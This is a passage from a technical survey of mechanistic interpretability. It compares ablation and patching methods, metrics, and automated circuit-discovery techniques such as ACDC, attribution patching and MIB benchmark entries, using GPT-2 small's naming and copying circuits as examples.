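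The replacement value also affects how close a circuit looks to the best possible one. Li and Janson searched for circuits with as few connections and as small a loss gap as possible, and compared them with Wang and colleagues' hand-built circuit. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had a gap only 29% smaller than the hand-built circuit's. Under the other methods, they found circuits with fewer connections than the hand-built one and gaps 84–85% smaller.

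In *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) pruned GPT-2 small to get a smaller model for one task at a time. They worked back from the last layer and removed each component whose ablation raised the KL divergence by less than a threshold. One task was to predict the third letter of an acronym, such as the "O" in "CEO" after "The Chief Executive Officer".

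Zero ablation could remove only about 20% of the non-embedding parameters before accuracy collapsed. Mean ablation removed 33% and kept accuracy at 100%, even though only two of the 144 heads remained. Replacing a head with its mean removes nearly as many parameters as deleting it, because only a constant vector has to be stored. The model evidently needed little more than a constant from the other 142 heads to get these letters right.

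On the naming task, García-Carrasco and colleagues' pruned models kept an average of 57% of the heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit and still chose the right name every time. They suggest that some of the missing heads contribute very little, and that others can be replaced with an average even though they looked important under a different kind of ablation. Accuracy may also miss part of the loss, since a model can become less confident and still choose the right name.

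### Patching between chosen prompts

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend activation patching over zero or mean ablation in most situations because it preserves whatever the two prompts share. The result depends on how the prompts differ, so they advise trying several alterations to the prompt. In the naming task, for example, one alteration can change the order of the names and another can remove the repetition.

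The result also depends on the direction of the patch. Noising inserts outputs from an altered prompt into a run on the original prompt, which tests whether a component is necessary for the behaviour. Denoising inserts outputs from the original prompt into a run on the altered one, which tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour.

If a prediction needs two heads together, noising either one breaks it, but denoising only one does not restore it. If either head is enough on its own, as with a name mover and a perfect backup, noising one has no effect, while denoising either restores the prediction. Zero and mean ablation behave like noising, so they can also miss heads that have substitutes.

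In denoising, inserting a late component's saved output may be enough to restore the behaviour, because that output already includes the work of the earlier components it read from. This doesn't show that the earlier components are unimportant.

In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) tested how the way a prompt is altered affects the results. In the naming task, they either changed the second "John" to "Mary" or added random noise to its embedding, then restored one head at a time. The two methods identified different sets of heads. With noise, head 0.10 appeared to work against the right answer, although Wang and colleagues had found that it helps. The head normally attends from the second "John" to the first, and the noise largely destroyed this pattern.

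The noise also disrupted the name movers. On normal sentences, they put 0.58 of their attention on the right name. With noise, they put 0.26 on the right name and 0.21 on the other. Restoring what the S-inhibition heads pass to the name movers fully recovered the logit difference after a name replacement but only about half of it after noise. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model in a state that never arose in training, and they recommend replacing names where possible.

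Even with realistic replacements, the result depends on which words are replaced. Replacing the second "John" missed most of the name movers, while replacing the two names in the first clause revealed all three with almost every combination of method and metric.

Li and Janson would still say that a realistic replacement can spoof the model, meaning that it supplies false information as well as removing the true information. If patching a "John" signal into a "Mary" sentence reverses the answer, Heimersheim and Nanda can conclude that the head carries information about the name. Li and Janson would say that the reversal overstates how much the head matters, because a model without the information would give an uncertain answer instead of a confident wrong one. Both interpretations are reasonable, but patching is better for finding out what information a head carries, and optimal ablation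 is better for estimating how much the model depends on the head.

Optimal ablation also works where suitable pairs of prompts are hard to construct. For example, adding "not" after "is" in "Paris is a city in the country of" moves every later word by one position, so replacement outputs taken from one prompt no longer line up with the words in the other.

### What each metric can miss

Huang shows how accuracy can hide the effect of an ablation. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of answers right on a simple copying task and 0% on addition. An ablation can't lower the addition score, because it is already 0%. On the copying task, the right word had a typical probability of only about 44%, so it could become much less likely and still be the model's first choice. Huang instead used the log probability of the right answer, which can change in both cases.

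Raw probability can miss heads that work against the correct answer because it cannot fall below zero. Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John" to "Mary", which reduced the model's probability for "Mary" as the next word to 3%. They then restored each head's original output in turn and counted an effect as notable if it was more than two standard deviations from the average. A head that works against "Mary" could lower the probability by at most 3 percentage points, so it could barely reach the threshold of −2.7 points. Negative name mover 11.10 scored −2.2 and went undetected. The logit difference has no such floor and did detect it. When they replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the probability of "Mary" fell to 0.05%, and the probability metric missed both negative name movers.

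When probability is the metric, a component's measured effect also depends on the rest of the model. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a logit might raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. When metrics disagree, they trust the logit difference most, but it can produce false positives. If the altered prompt makes the model favour "John", any patch that damages the model indiscriminately will reduce that preference and look like support for "Mary". Checking the two logits separately reveals this.

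### Controls for a copying task

Removing almost any head changes the predictions slightly, so researchers need to know how large an effect to expect from an arbitrary head. Huang's study of GPT-2 small included a comparison with arbitrary heads. In the copying task, the prompt contains four common words, a full stop and the first three words again, and the model should predict the fourth.

Huang first corrected the code described earlier, which failed to isolate single heads. The faulty and correct results were almost uncorrelated, both in GPT-2 small (0.057) and in DistilGPT2, a related model with six layers (0.001). No choice of metric or control can correct for such an error, so Huang added automatic tests to confirm that the code removes only the intended head.

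Using the correct method, Huang ranked all 144 heads on 100 examples, then measured the top five on 100 new ones. The new examples matter because a head can rank high partly by luck. Luck had little effect here, since the rankings on the two sets had a correlation of 0.974. On the new examples, removing one of the five heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, which cut its probability by about a third.

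| Set of five heads | Average effect on copying | Range from the 5th to the 95th percentile |
|---|---:|---:|
| Selected heads | 0.412 | – |
| Random heads, 1,000 draws | 0.029 | −0.033 to 0.113 |
| Other heads from the same layers, 1,000 draws | 0.051 | 0.001 to 0.098 |

None of the random sets had as large an effect as the selected heads ($p=0.001$, the smallest value possible with 1,000 draws). The layer-matched sets are the stricter control because they contain as many heads from each layer as the selected set, but none of the selected heads. The result therefore can't be due to early layers being generally more important.

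These controls don't show that the heads matter especially for copying. To test that, Huang subtracted the heads' effect on addition from their effect on copying. Removing the heads did about two thirds as much damage on addition as on copying, a difference of 0.139. Among random sets of five heads, 7.8% had a difference at least as large ($p=0.078$). In a rerun with 500 examples per task, which Huang had committed to in advance, the difference fell to 0.056 ($p=0.274$). The evidence for a copying-specific effect in GPT-2 small is therefore weak.

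In DistilGPT2, the selected heads did have a specific effect, with a difference of 0.492 ($p=0.001$). Addition is a questionable control for either model because neither got any sums right. The effect on the right answer's probability may mostly reflect how readily the model predicts numbers. Tasks that the model can perform would be more informative controls, and a fuller test of specificity would use many of them.

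### Why the top heads aren't induction heads

Huang's top five heads on the copying task were 0.0, 0.7, 0.10, 1.3 and 11.0, four of them in the first two layers and one in the last. None of the heads that other researchers call induction heads in GPT-2 small is among them, although copying is a simple case of what induction heads do. Those heads are in the middle layers and include 5.5 and 6.9 from Wang and colleagues' circuit. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes 5.5 as mostly matching a single token and 5.1 as specialising in longer matches.

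At least three of Huang's heads can't be induction heads of the usual kind, because they are in layer 0 and have no earlier previous-token head to read from. The top five also don't include 2.2 or 4.11, the previous-token heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit. Head 0.10 might help with copying, because it is one of the duplicate token heads in that circuit. Zhang and Nanda call it a "fuzzy" duplicate token head.

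There are several possible explanations for the mismatch:

- **Redundancy:** GPT-2 small has several induction heads, so the others may be able to copy the word when one is missing. Huang measured the effect of removing each head alone.
- **General dependence on early layers:** Every later component can read what the first layers write, so removing an early head might disrupt copying without the head doing any copying. Zhang and Nanda note that GPT-2's first MLP strongly affects its output whatever the task. The weak evidence for specificity fits this explanation.
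- **Zero ablation:** Later components may rely on a part of an early head's output that is the same on every text. Zero ablation would remove it, but mean ablation would not. Huang used only zero ablation and lists this as a limitation.

The last explanation seems especially plausible given Li and Janson's results, although they studied a different task. Repeating the experiment with mean or optimal ablation would test it directly. If the early heads' effects largely disappeared, the model would need their usual output but little of the information they carry about the text. If the effects remained, the next step would be to find out what that information is.

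The mismatch is compatible with the label "induction head", which describes what a head does rather than the effect of removing it alone. Induction heads could also rank just below the top five. The result is a reason not to identify the heads that perform a task by choosing those whose removal does the most damage.

### When an ablation supports a causal claim

Whether an ablation is good enough depends on the claim it is meant to support. Each claim in the table below also needs the evidence required for the claims above it.

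| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The model uses information from the head | The code removes only that head, the metric has room to change, and the effect remains under mean or optimal ablation |
| The head matters more than most | The effect appears on examples not used to select the head, and exceeds that of random heads and heads from the same layer |
| The head matters for this task in particular | The effect is larger than on other tasks the model can perform, by more than for random heads, and this holds in a second experiment |
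| The head performs a particular function | Patching shows what information it carries, tests of its attention and output match the proposed function, and the account predicts results on new prompts |

Ablation alone can't support the last claim. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends combining several kinds of evidence: patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement for the circuit preserves it, and the results hold on new examples. It also suggests patching unrelated parts of the model as a control. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) treats a reported effect as an average over a population of tests, so researchers need to say how they chose the prompts and the components.

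Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers should also state the assumptions that connect an effect to a causal explanation. They list three for patching: the circuit includes every relevant pathway, the patch doesn't activate a normally dormant pathway, and the metric captures the behaviour in question. They want researchers to test at least one assumption and explain how the conclusion would change if it failed. None of the ten papers they examined had a section stating such assumptions, though six discussed some of them. They also report finding no such section in another 30 papers, but the assessors saw only the titles, abstracts and publication details of those papers, so they couldn't have known whether the main text had one.

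A head may matter even if removing it has no effect. Lin and Liu note that removing one component may do nothing because the model spreads the relevant information across several. Before concluding that a head has no role, a researcher should remove it together with its likely substitutes, or test whether restoring it alone brings the behaviour back.

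## Automated circuit discovery tested against head importance scores

Wang and colleagues traced their circuit by hand, using the result of each patching experiment to decide what to test next. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) automated this process with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). They also adapted Michel and colleagues' head importance score to find circuits, and tested both methods on circuits that people had already found. The results allow a direct comparison, but the outcome depends heavily on the settings.

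### How ACDC works

Conmy and colleagues noticed that earlier circuit studies had followed the same three steps:

1. Choose a behaviour, collect prompts that produce it, and choose a metric for how well the model performs.
2. Represent the model as a graph. The nodes might be heads and MLPs, and the edges are the connections between them.
3. Patch the edges one after another and remove those that don't matter.

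Researchers then work out what the remaining components do, often repeating the steps with different prompts. ACDC automates only the third step.

One of the earlier studies examined the Greater-Than task, in which GPT-2 small continues "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. The metric is the probability of numbers above 17 minus the probability of 17 or below. In the graph, each component has an edge to every later one, because they all share the residual stream. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges when each head's queries, keys and values count as separate nodes.

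ACDC needs the full graph $G$, a set of prompts $x_i$, a corrupted version $x_i'$ of each prompt, and a threshold $\tau$. To test a smaller graph $H$, it runs the model on $x_i$, but every edge missing from $H$ carries the value it would have on $x_i'$. The cost of using $H$ is the average KL divergence from the full model's predictions:

$$D(H)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{KL}\bigl(G(x_i)\,\|\,H(x_i,x_i')\bigr)$$

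The algorithm then runs as follows:

1. Set $H$ equal to the full graph.
2. Sort the nodes from the output back to the input.
3. Take the next node $v$ and go through the edges that enter it.
4. For each edge, compute $D(H_{\text{new}})$, where $H_{\text{new}}$ is $H$ without that edge.
5. If $D(H_{\text{new}})-D(H)<\tau$, remove the edge permanently. Otherwise keep it.
6. Return $H$ after the last node.

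In a made-up example, a model has four nodes: an input, head A, head B in a later layer, and an output. Six edges connect them, and $\tau$ is 0.05.

| Edge tested | $D$ with the edge | $D$ without it | Increase | Decision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| B → output | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | Keep |
| A → output | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 | Remove |
| Input → output | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 | Remove |
| A → B | 0.03 | 0.75 | 0.72 | Keep |
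| Input → B | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.04 | Remove |
| Input → A | 0.07 | 0.90 | 0.83 | Keep |

The resulting circuit runs from the input to A, then B, then the output. Its divergence is 0.07, which exceeds $\tau$ because the threshold limits the increase from each removal, not the total. In a model with thousands of edges, many small increases can add up.

The order in which ACDC tests heads can also affect which ones it keeps. Conmy and colleagues built a toy model in which either of two heads is enough to produce the output. ACDC removed the first head it tested and kept the other. The importance score missed both, because a slight change to either head has no effect while the other is active.

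### Circuits that ACDC recovered

On the Greater-Than task, ACDC selected 68 of the roughly 32,000 edges. All 68 were in the circuit that earlier researchers had found by hand, and they covered all five of its component types. The hand-found circuit has 262 edges in Conmy and colleagues' implementation, so ACDC recovered about a quarter of them. This run used the task's own metric instead of KL divergence.

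On the naming task, ACDC used KL divergence and kept nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues identified. The run used 50 sentences from a single template and took eight minutes on one GPU. The nine heads included name movers and S-inhibition heads and were enough to complete the task.

In both cases, ACDC was precise but left out much of the published circuit. Each result also comes from a single run at one threshold, and a researcher studying a new behaviour would have no published circuit to help choose that threshold.

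### The comparison with importance scores

To compare methods without relying on one threshold, Conmy and colleagues varied the number of components each method kept. At each setting, they measured what share of the circuit found by hand the method recovered and what share of the other components it wrongly included. The area under the resulting curve (AUC) is 1 for a perfect method and 0.5 for guessing.

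They adapted the importance score in three ways. They replaced the loss with a metric $F$, applied the score to other components as well as heads, and used corrupted outputs where Michel and colleagues had used zeros. The switch $\xi$ now mixes a component's normal output $C(x)$ with its corrupted output $C(x')$:

$$\xi\,C(x)+(1-\xi)\,C(x')$$

The slope of the metric at $\xi=1$ gives the new score:

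$$I_C=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bigl(C(x_i)-C(x_i')\bigr)\cdot\frac{\partial F(x_i)}{\partial C(x_i)}\right|$$

A third method, subnetwork probing, uses gradient descent to learn a mask over the components, with a penalty for each component it keeps. It resembles Voita and colleagues' gates, but it leaves the model's weights fixed.

The first comparison uses KL divergence and corrupted outputs to identify which nodes belong to the circuit. In the Docstring task, a small attention-only model predicts the next variable name in a Python function's documentation.

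| Task | ACDC | Importance score | Subnetwork probing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Docstring | 0.950 | 0.881 | 0.928 |
| Greater-Than | 0.890 | 0.642 | 0.827 |
| Naming | 0.880 | 0.668 | 0.842 |

ACDC did best on all three tasks, and the importance score did worst. Other settings reverse this order, as the results for finding edges on the naming task show:

| Metric | Replacement | ACDC | Importance score |
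|---|---|---:|---:|
| KL divergence | Corrupted | 0.869 | 0.789 |
| Logit difference | Corrupted | 0.589 | 0.836 |
| KL divergence | Zero | 0.539 | 0.792 |
| Logit difference | Zero | 0.447 | 0.836 |

ACDC's AUC ranges from good to worse than guessing, while the importance score's AUC hardly changes. That stability may be partly an artefact. With the task metrics, the importance score's edge results are the same to three decimal places for zero and corrupted outputs on all five tasks that Conmy and colleagues tested. The formula gives different scores in the two cases, so both sets of results may come from the same runs. The zero-ablation results are therefore better evidence that ACDC is sensitive to its settings than that the importance score is robust.

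The KL results have another problem. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, point out that an unaltered model's KL divergence from itself is zero, the lowest possible value, so the slope at that point is also zero. The formula above would then give every component an importance score of zero. Conmy and colleagues may have measured the slope at another point, or the ranking may reflect rounding errors.

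The task metrics avoid this problem and make a fairer comparison. With these metrics and corrupted outputs, ACDC was still better at finding nodes on all three language tasks, though by a smaller margin than with KL divergence. It scored 0.938 against 0.889 on Docstring, 0.766 against 0.631 on Greater-Than, and 0.777 against 0.728 on the naming task. It was better at finding edges only on Docstring.

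ACDC's edge AUC on Greater-Than was 0.461 with the task metric, worse than guessing, even though the successful 68-edge run used the same metric. ACDC can evidently find an accurate circuit at one threshold and still do badly across the whole range of thresholds. Conmy and colleagues consider it the best of the three methods overall but also describe it as "not robust", and their data support the second judgement better.

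### The limits of hand-found circuits

An AUC of 1 would mean only that a method's results match the circuits earlier researchers found by hand. Conmy and colleagues acknowledge that these circuits probably contain unnecessary edges and lack some important ones. To turn Wang and colleagues' diagram into a list of edges, they connected every head in one class to every head in the next, which gave 1,041 edges. Nobody had tested all of these separately. Connecting the heads this way may favour the importance score, which selects whole components and then counts every edge between them.

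The comparison is also partly circular. Wang and colleagues found the heads in their circuit by patching in outputs from sentences with unrelated names, and ACDC automates much the same process. Agreement between the two methods shows that the automation works, but it is weaker evidence that the circuit is right.

The negative name movers show how the choice of metric affects what a method can find. They lower the logit difference, so ACDC discards them when it is set to keep that difference high, and it didn't recover them at any threshold. With KL divergence, it found them only at a very low threshold, where it kept 443 edges and included several heads not in the published circuit. The importance score takes absolute values, so a harmful head can rank as high as a helpful one. This may partly explain why the score did better than ACDC with the logit difference.

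For two of the other tasks, reversing a list and computing proportions, the correct circuit is reliably known because the small transformers were compiled directly from a known algorithm. With zero ablation and the task metric, ACDC recovered the edges of both circuits perfectly, while the importance score reached 0.577 and 0.679. With corrupted outputs, ACDC scored only 0.200 and 0.679. Zero ablation therefore worked well for the compiled models but poorly for the naming task, and a researcher working on an unfamiliar circuit wouldn't know which case applied.

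Conmy and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't need a known circuit. They searched a two-layer model for small circuits that reproduce its predictions on repeated text, and ACDC did slightly better than the other methods for circuits of more than 20 edges. They then shuffled the model's weights so that it could no longer do the task. A good method should find nothing useful in the shuffled model, but with zero ablation, the importance score and subnetwork probing both found circuits that partly matched the original predictions. They conclude that these two methods are somewhat more likely to find circuits that don't exist.

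### From importance scores to attribution patching

Despite its mixed results, the importance score resembles later methods more than ACDC does. Its adapted form is almost the same as attribution patching, a fast approximation to activation patching that Neel Nanda described in 2023.

Where activation patching measures the effect of replacing $C(x)$ with $C(x')$, attribution patching estimates it from the slope:

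$$F_{\text{patched}}-F(x)\approx\bigl(C(x')-C(x)\bigr)\cdot\frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial C(x)}$$

The right-hand side is the product inside the absolute value in $I_C$, with the opposite sign. The adapted importance score is therefore the average absolute value of the attribution patching estimate, apart from a rescaling within each layer. If $C(x')$ is zero, the product is the same as in Michel and colleagues' original score.

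Syed and colleagues applied attribution patching to edges. An edge adds its value to the input of a later component, so the slope for the edge equals the slope for that input, which an ordinary backward pass computes. Scoring every edge therefore takes only two forward passes and one backward pass, while ACDC needs a separate forward pass for each edge it tests. Keeping the highest-scoring edges gave a higher AUC than ACDC on two of the three language tasks, and ACDC with KL divergence did better on the third.

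Attribution patching succeeded despite inaccurate estimates. On the Docstring task, its estimates correlated only weakly with the actual effects of patching ($R^2=0.27$) and overestimated them by about a factor of two. Some of the worst errors involved edges from the model's embeddings. Running ACDC on the edges that remained after attribution patching gave better results than attribution patching alone, so Syed and colleagues recommend running attribution patching first and then ACDC.

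The sign of a score also carries information that the absolute value discards. On the naming task, edges from the name movers mostly had negative scores, meaning that patching them would lower the logit difference, while edges from the negative name movers mostly had positive scores. Scores for the S-inhibition heads and the earlier classes were centred on zero. The sign therefore separates heads that write for the answer from those that write against it, but is of little use for identifying the heads that direct them.

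### More accurate estimates

A slope at one point can badly underestimate the effect of a large change, as in the earlier toy example, where the slope was 0.07 and the effect of removing the head was 0.67. Integrated gradients reduce this error by averaging the slope at several points between the corrupted and original values. With five points at $\xi=0.2, 0.4,\dots,1$, the average is 0.49, and more points bring it closer to 0.67.

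*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions of this method for circuits. One gradually moves the input embeddings from the corrupted prompt to the original, and the other does the same with the outputs of components inside the model. The second takes more computation because it repeats the process for each layer.

A more recent method corrects the estimate with second derivatives. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the error for a component with output $a$ and change $\delta$ as

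$$F(a+\delta)-F(a)-\nabla F(a)\cdot\delta=\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\delta+\text{smaller terms}$$

where $H$ contains the second derivatives of the metric with respect to the component's output. They found that the error comes mainly from how later parts of the network respond, and that the curvature of the component itself hardly predicts it. The correction term takes one extra backward pass.

In GPT-2 small, head 4.11 from the naming circuit ranked seventh under exact patching but 27th under attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. The correction moved it up to 12th. A better estimate of a head's effect doesn't show what the head does, however. Zhang and Wang call 4.11 a duplicate token head, while Wang and colleagues classify it as a previous token head.

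On the naming task in Llama-3.1-8B, a single correction reduced the average error for the five most important components from 19.8% to 8.4%, and splitting the correction into five smaller steps reduced it to 3.5%. In Pythia-410M, a single correction raised the error from 22.3% to 47.5% because the change in activations was too large, but using five steps lowered it to 18.0%. Zhang and Wang also use the size of the correction relative to the original estimate to flag the heads that need correcting.

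### Scoring circuits without a known answer

Instead of comparing methods with hand-found circuits, researchers can measure how faithfully each method's circuits reproduce the model's behavior. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) note in *CircuitKIT* that Miller and colleagues, whose naming-circuit results were described earlier, also found that changing the ablation method can reverse the ranking of circuit discovery methods. Faithfulness scores from different papers are therefore comparable only if the ablations match. *CircuitKIT* is a software library that applies several discovery methods to the same task and reports six checks on each circuit instead of one score.

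The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) deals with the problem by specifying the corrupted prompts for every task. Mueller and colleagues point out that the choice of corrupted prompts partly defines the task. For instance, if the corrupted prompt replaces a name with a random one, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random name. The benchmark covers the naming task, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question, in models from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B.

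Let $m$ be the logit difference between the answers to the original and corrupted prompts. The faithfulness of a circuit $C$ is

$$f(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)}$$

where $N$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component ablated. A circuit that matches the full model scores 1. Each method submits circuits of different sizes, from 0.1% of the edges upwards, and two scores summarise the results:

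$$\mathrm{CPR}=\int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk\qquad\mathrm{CMD}=\int_0^1|1-f(C_k)|\,dk$$

Here $C_k$ is the circuit containing a proportion $k$ of the edges. CPR measures how well the circuits perform (higher is better), and CMD measures how far they are from matching the model (lower is better). Suppose a method's circuits have a faithfulness of 0.5 at half of the sizes and 1.5 at the other half. The CPR is 1.0, the same as for circuits that match the model at every size, but the CMD is 0.5, because the errors don't cancel out.

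The benchmark also includes a model trained to implement a known circuit for the naming task, so the researchers can calculate an AUC for each method.

| Method | CMD, naming task in GPT-2 small | AUC, known circuit |
|---|---:|---:|
| Random | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching of edges | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients over inputs, edges | 0.03 | 0.71 |
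| Integrated gradients over activations, edges | 0.03 | 0.81 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.30 |

Exact patching produced the most faithful circuits for GPT-2 small but did worse than random at recovering the known circuit in another model. Mueller and colleagues suggest they may have used too few examples because exact patching is slow. They also note that the effects of patching edges one at a time may not predict the effect of patching several together.

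Scoring whole components, which is closest to Michel and colleagues' approach, did poorly on both measures, probably in large part because of how the benchmark measures circuit size. Including a head means including all its outgoing edges, so a circuit made of whole heads can't be as small as one made of selected edges. The result doesn't show that the heads were ranked badly.

Integrated gradients over inputs did best on average across the benchmark. The published results don't include ACDC.

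### The best current methods

The most successful methods since 2025 either combine several scores or learn a ranking by gradient descent. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that one team averaged the scores from four methods and reached a CPR of 2.43 on the naming task in GPT-2 small, compared with 1.85 for integrated gradients over inputs. Another team kept only edges whose scores had the same sign across different samples of the data, which made the circuits behave more like the full model.

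A CPR of 2.43 means that, averaged over sizes, the circuits recovered more than twice the difference in logit difference between the intact and ablated models. They could do this by leaving out heads that reduce the logit difference, such as the negative name movers. A high CPR may therefore mean that a circuit omits part of the model's mechanism.

*Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) learns one ranking of components for circuits of all sizes. At each training step, the method picks a random number $k$, keeps roughly the $k$ highest-ranked components, replaces the rest with corrupted values, and adjusts the ranking to preserve the original answer. The first adjustment uses the same product of difference and slope as attribution patching, but calculates it on a partly patched model. Averaged over the random choices of $k$, one step of plain gradient descent gives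 the same scores as a form of integrated gradients, and the method continues training from there. When the paper was written, in September 2026, the method ranked first on the benchmark's leaderboard, with an average CPR of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up.

Arora and colleagues acknowledge two flaws in CPR: faithfulness far above 1 at some circuit sizes can make up for poor results at others, and large circuits account for most of the score. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, re-evaluated the released circuits and found that much of their lead in CPR came from overshooting the full model. Their own method, JuntaLearner, averaged a CMD of about 0.24 across twelve model-task combinations, compared with about 0.92 for Matryoshka attribution.

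JuntaLearner patches sets of heads together and learns which sets damage task performance most, starting with large sets and shrinking them. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared it with other ways of ranking heads on five tasks in three models. They measured the damage from removing the top heads (necessity), task performance with all other heads patched (faithfulness), and the damage to the task minus the average damage to other tasks (specificity). The averages below give extra weight to small circuits, and higher values are better.

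| Ranking of heads | Necessity | Faithfulness | Specificity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| JuntaLearner | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Exact patching, signed | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Exact patching, absolute | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Attribution patching, signed | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Attribution patching, absolute | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| Matryoshka attribution | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |

Patching one head at a time did almost as well as JuntaLearner. Keeping the sign of the scores made a much larger difference. Attribution patching did better on all three measures without taking absolute values, a step it shares with Michel and colleagues' score. Heads score well on these measures if they support the behaviour, but taking absolute values also gives high ranks to heads that oppose it. Absolute values may still be better for recovering Wang and colleagues' whole circuit, which includes the negative heads.

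JuntaLearner's clearest practical advantage is speed on large models. On the slowest task with Llama-3.1-8B, it took about 15 minutes, while exact patching took 97. Exact patching was faster on the smaller models.

Heads can score high on necessity for a task without being specific to it. In Qwen3-1.7B, signed integrated gradients matched the strongest methods on necessity for four of the five tasks but had negative specificity on three. The same heads tended to rank near the top for different tasks, which resembles Huang's finding that the heads most important for copying also mattered for addition.

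Other methods do best on particular tests. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), a variant of attribution patching that changes how gradients pass backwards through the model had the best CMD on three of five Llama 3.1 tasks. *IBCircuit* (2026) repeats Conmy and colleagues' test on nodes with a new learned mask, which did better than ACDC on the naming task and worse on Greater-Than. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes another mask method that found equally faithful GPT-2 circuits with less than half as many edges as those from ACDC or attribution patching. No method is best for every purpose, and researchers who want to explain the whole mechanism should give CMD more weight than CPR.

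### Letting AI agents name the functions

All these methods produce a list of components or edges, but people still have to work out what each one does. A few recent studies try to automate this step. *S^3martCirc* (2026) describes a method that interprets components while searching for the circuit. On the acronym task in GPT-2, removing its circuit lowered accuracy by 97.5%, compared with 54.7% for the next best method, activation patching. This is evidence that the interpretations help locate important components, but not that they are correct.

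Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, tested the interpretations themselves. They gave an AI agent using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 the components of six published circuits and asked it to explain each component. The agent could inspect attention patterns, convert internal vectors into token probabilities, and run activation patching on prompts it wrote itself. It proposed several hypotheses, chose experiments, and revised its explanation until it reached a conclusion, making an average of 14 tool calls per component. Another model, GPT-5, then matched the agent's explanations with the published ones.

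The agent agreed with the published explanations fairly often, but rarely on every component of a circuit. It did no better than the same model given a fixed set of experimental results and one chance to answer. The agent had also tested whether its hypotheses held for new kinds of prompt, but those tests did not count toward its score.

Some disagreements may come from errors in the published work. Earlier researchers had described head 2.6 in Pythia-160M as a previous token head, but the agent's experiments didn't consistently show this. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases.

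A more serious problem is that Claude could reproduce one of the answers from memory. When asked about the naming circuit without running any experiments, it listed the classes of heads, their functions and most of their exact positions. For example, it correctly gave 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 as name movers, but wrongly added 1.4 and 2.2 to the duplicate token heads. GPT-5, the judge, could also reproduce parts of the circuit. Claude's output during the experiments didn't mention recognising the task and usually avoided the original terminology, so the problem would have been easy to miss. For some other tasks, Claude could guess a plausible mechanism from the prompts alone.

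Haklay and colleagues tested whether the agent was just reciting from memory by mixing its experimental results with scrambled versions. If it relied only on memory, the scrambling should have made no difference. Accuracy on the naming task changed little until more than 70% of the mixture was scrambled, and then fell sharply. The agent therefore used the evidence, but the result at lower levels of scrambling is ambiguous, because it might have recognised the real pattern through the noise or filled in the gaps from memory.

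A better test would use unpublished circuits, but then there would be no explanations to compare with. Haklay and colleagues propose checking whether heads that the agent groups together are interchangeable. They swap the QK weights of two heads, then separately the OV weights, and measure how much the model's predictions change. If two heads have the same function, swapping their weights should change the predictions little.

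On the naming task, Wang and colleagues' classes scored 0.21 on a scale from −1 to 1, while random groups averaged −0.28 and the agent's groups averaged 0.03. Groupings with higher scores also tended to agree more with the published classes on this task, but there was almost no such relationship for the naming task in Pythia-160M. The test covers only the grouping, so an agent could correctly put the name movers together, describe their function wrongly, and still score high.

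## How models compensate for a removed head

A head can help produce an answer and still have an ablation score close to zero, because other parts of the model make up for its absence. Sometimes those parts were already supplying the same information, and the simplest example of this is an OR gate. In other cases they change their output once the head is gone, which researchers call self-repair.

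### Two heads, either of which is enough

Suppose that heads A and B each write a 1 when they find "Mary", and that a later MLP turns their outputs $a$ and $b$ into a logit difference of

$$3\,\bigl(1-\max(0,\;1-a-b)\bigr)$$

The logit difference is 3 with both heads, 3 with either one alone, and 0 with neither. Ablating one head at a time would therefore make both look unimportant, even though the behaviour disappears when both are removed.

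Shapley values, a method from game theory, divide the credit between the heads. A researcher removes the heads one after another in every possible order and averages the damage that each head's removal does. If A is removed first, the damage is 0, and removing B then does 3 units of damage. In the other order, the damage is 0 for B and 3 for A, so each head gets 1.5.

The table compares the OR gate with an AND gate, which needs both heads, and with two heads that each add 1.5 independently.

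| Arrangement | Damage without A | Damage without B | Damage without both | Interaction | Shapley value of each head |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| OR gate | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Independent | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| AND gate | 3 | 3 | 3 | −3 | 1.5 |

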